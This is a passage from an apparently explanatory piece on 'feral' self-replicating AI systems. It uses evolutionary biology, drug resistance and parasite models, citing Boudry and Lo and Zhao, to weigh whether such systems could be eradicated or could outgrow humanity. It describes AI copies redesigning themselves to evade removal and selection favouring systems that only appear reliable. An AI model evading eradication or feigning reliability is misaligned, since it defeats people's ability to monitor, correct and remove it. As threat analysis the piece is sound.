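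If none of the ten million had been resistant, the same campaign would almost certainly have worked, because the survivors would have made only about a million new copies before dying out. If one new copy in a billion became resistant by accident, the chance of any resistance arising would have been about 0.1%. Thorough removal therefore strengthens selection for resistance but also leaves fewer chances for it to arise. Using several methods at once would also help, which is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with a combination of drugs. But all this assumes that resistance arises by accident. A capable AI system might work out why its copies were disappearing and redesign them.

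Boudry agrees that feral AI systems would probably be very hard to eliminate, noting that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he expects a continuing arms race in which neither side wins permanently. Computer viruses have competed with security software for decades without a catastrophic result, because defenders usually respond to a new virus long before it has infected every computer. He expects docile AI systems to help defenders find feral ones. He adds that parasites and predators rarely drive their hosts or prey to extinction. He thinks AI could win permanently only if a system improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

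Some species in nature do drive others to extinction. Boudry acknowledges that humans did this to several species of large animals, but argues that feral AI systems would face domesticated AI systems rather than large, unintelligent animals. A fungal disease has also wiped out dozens of amphibian species. An arms race can do serious harm even without a final winner, as with resistant bacteria.

Defenders may also have little time. If copies last an hour and defenders need a week to respond, the feral population goes through 168 generations between responses. A variant with a 10% advantage could grow from one in a million copies to more than half in that time. Defenders could respond faster by using their own AI systems, but they would need to know those systems were reliable, which is difficult if selection has favoured systems that only appear reliable.

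Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence supports Boudry's comparison with parasites as long as AI systems depend entirely on people to recover from failures. When the human population declines, the AI population then becomes more vulnerable and eventually collapses, which gives people a chance to recover. If AI systems can restore themselves well enough to keep growing without human help, their population can expand while the human population declines towards zero.
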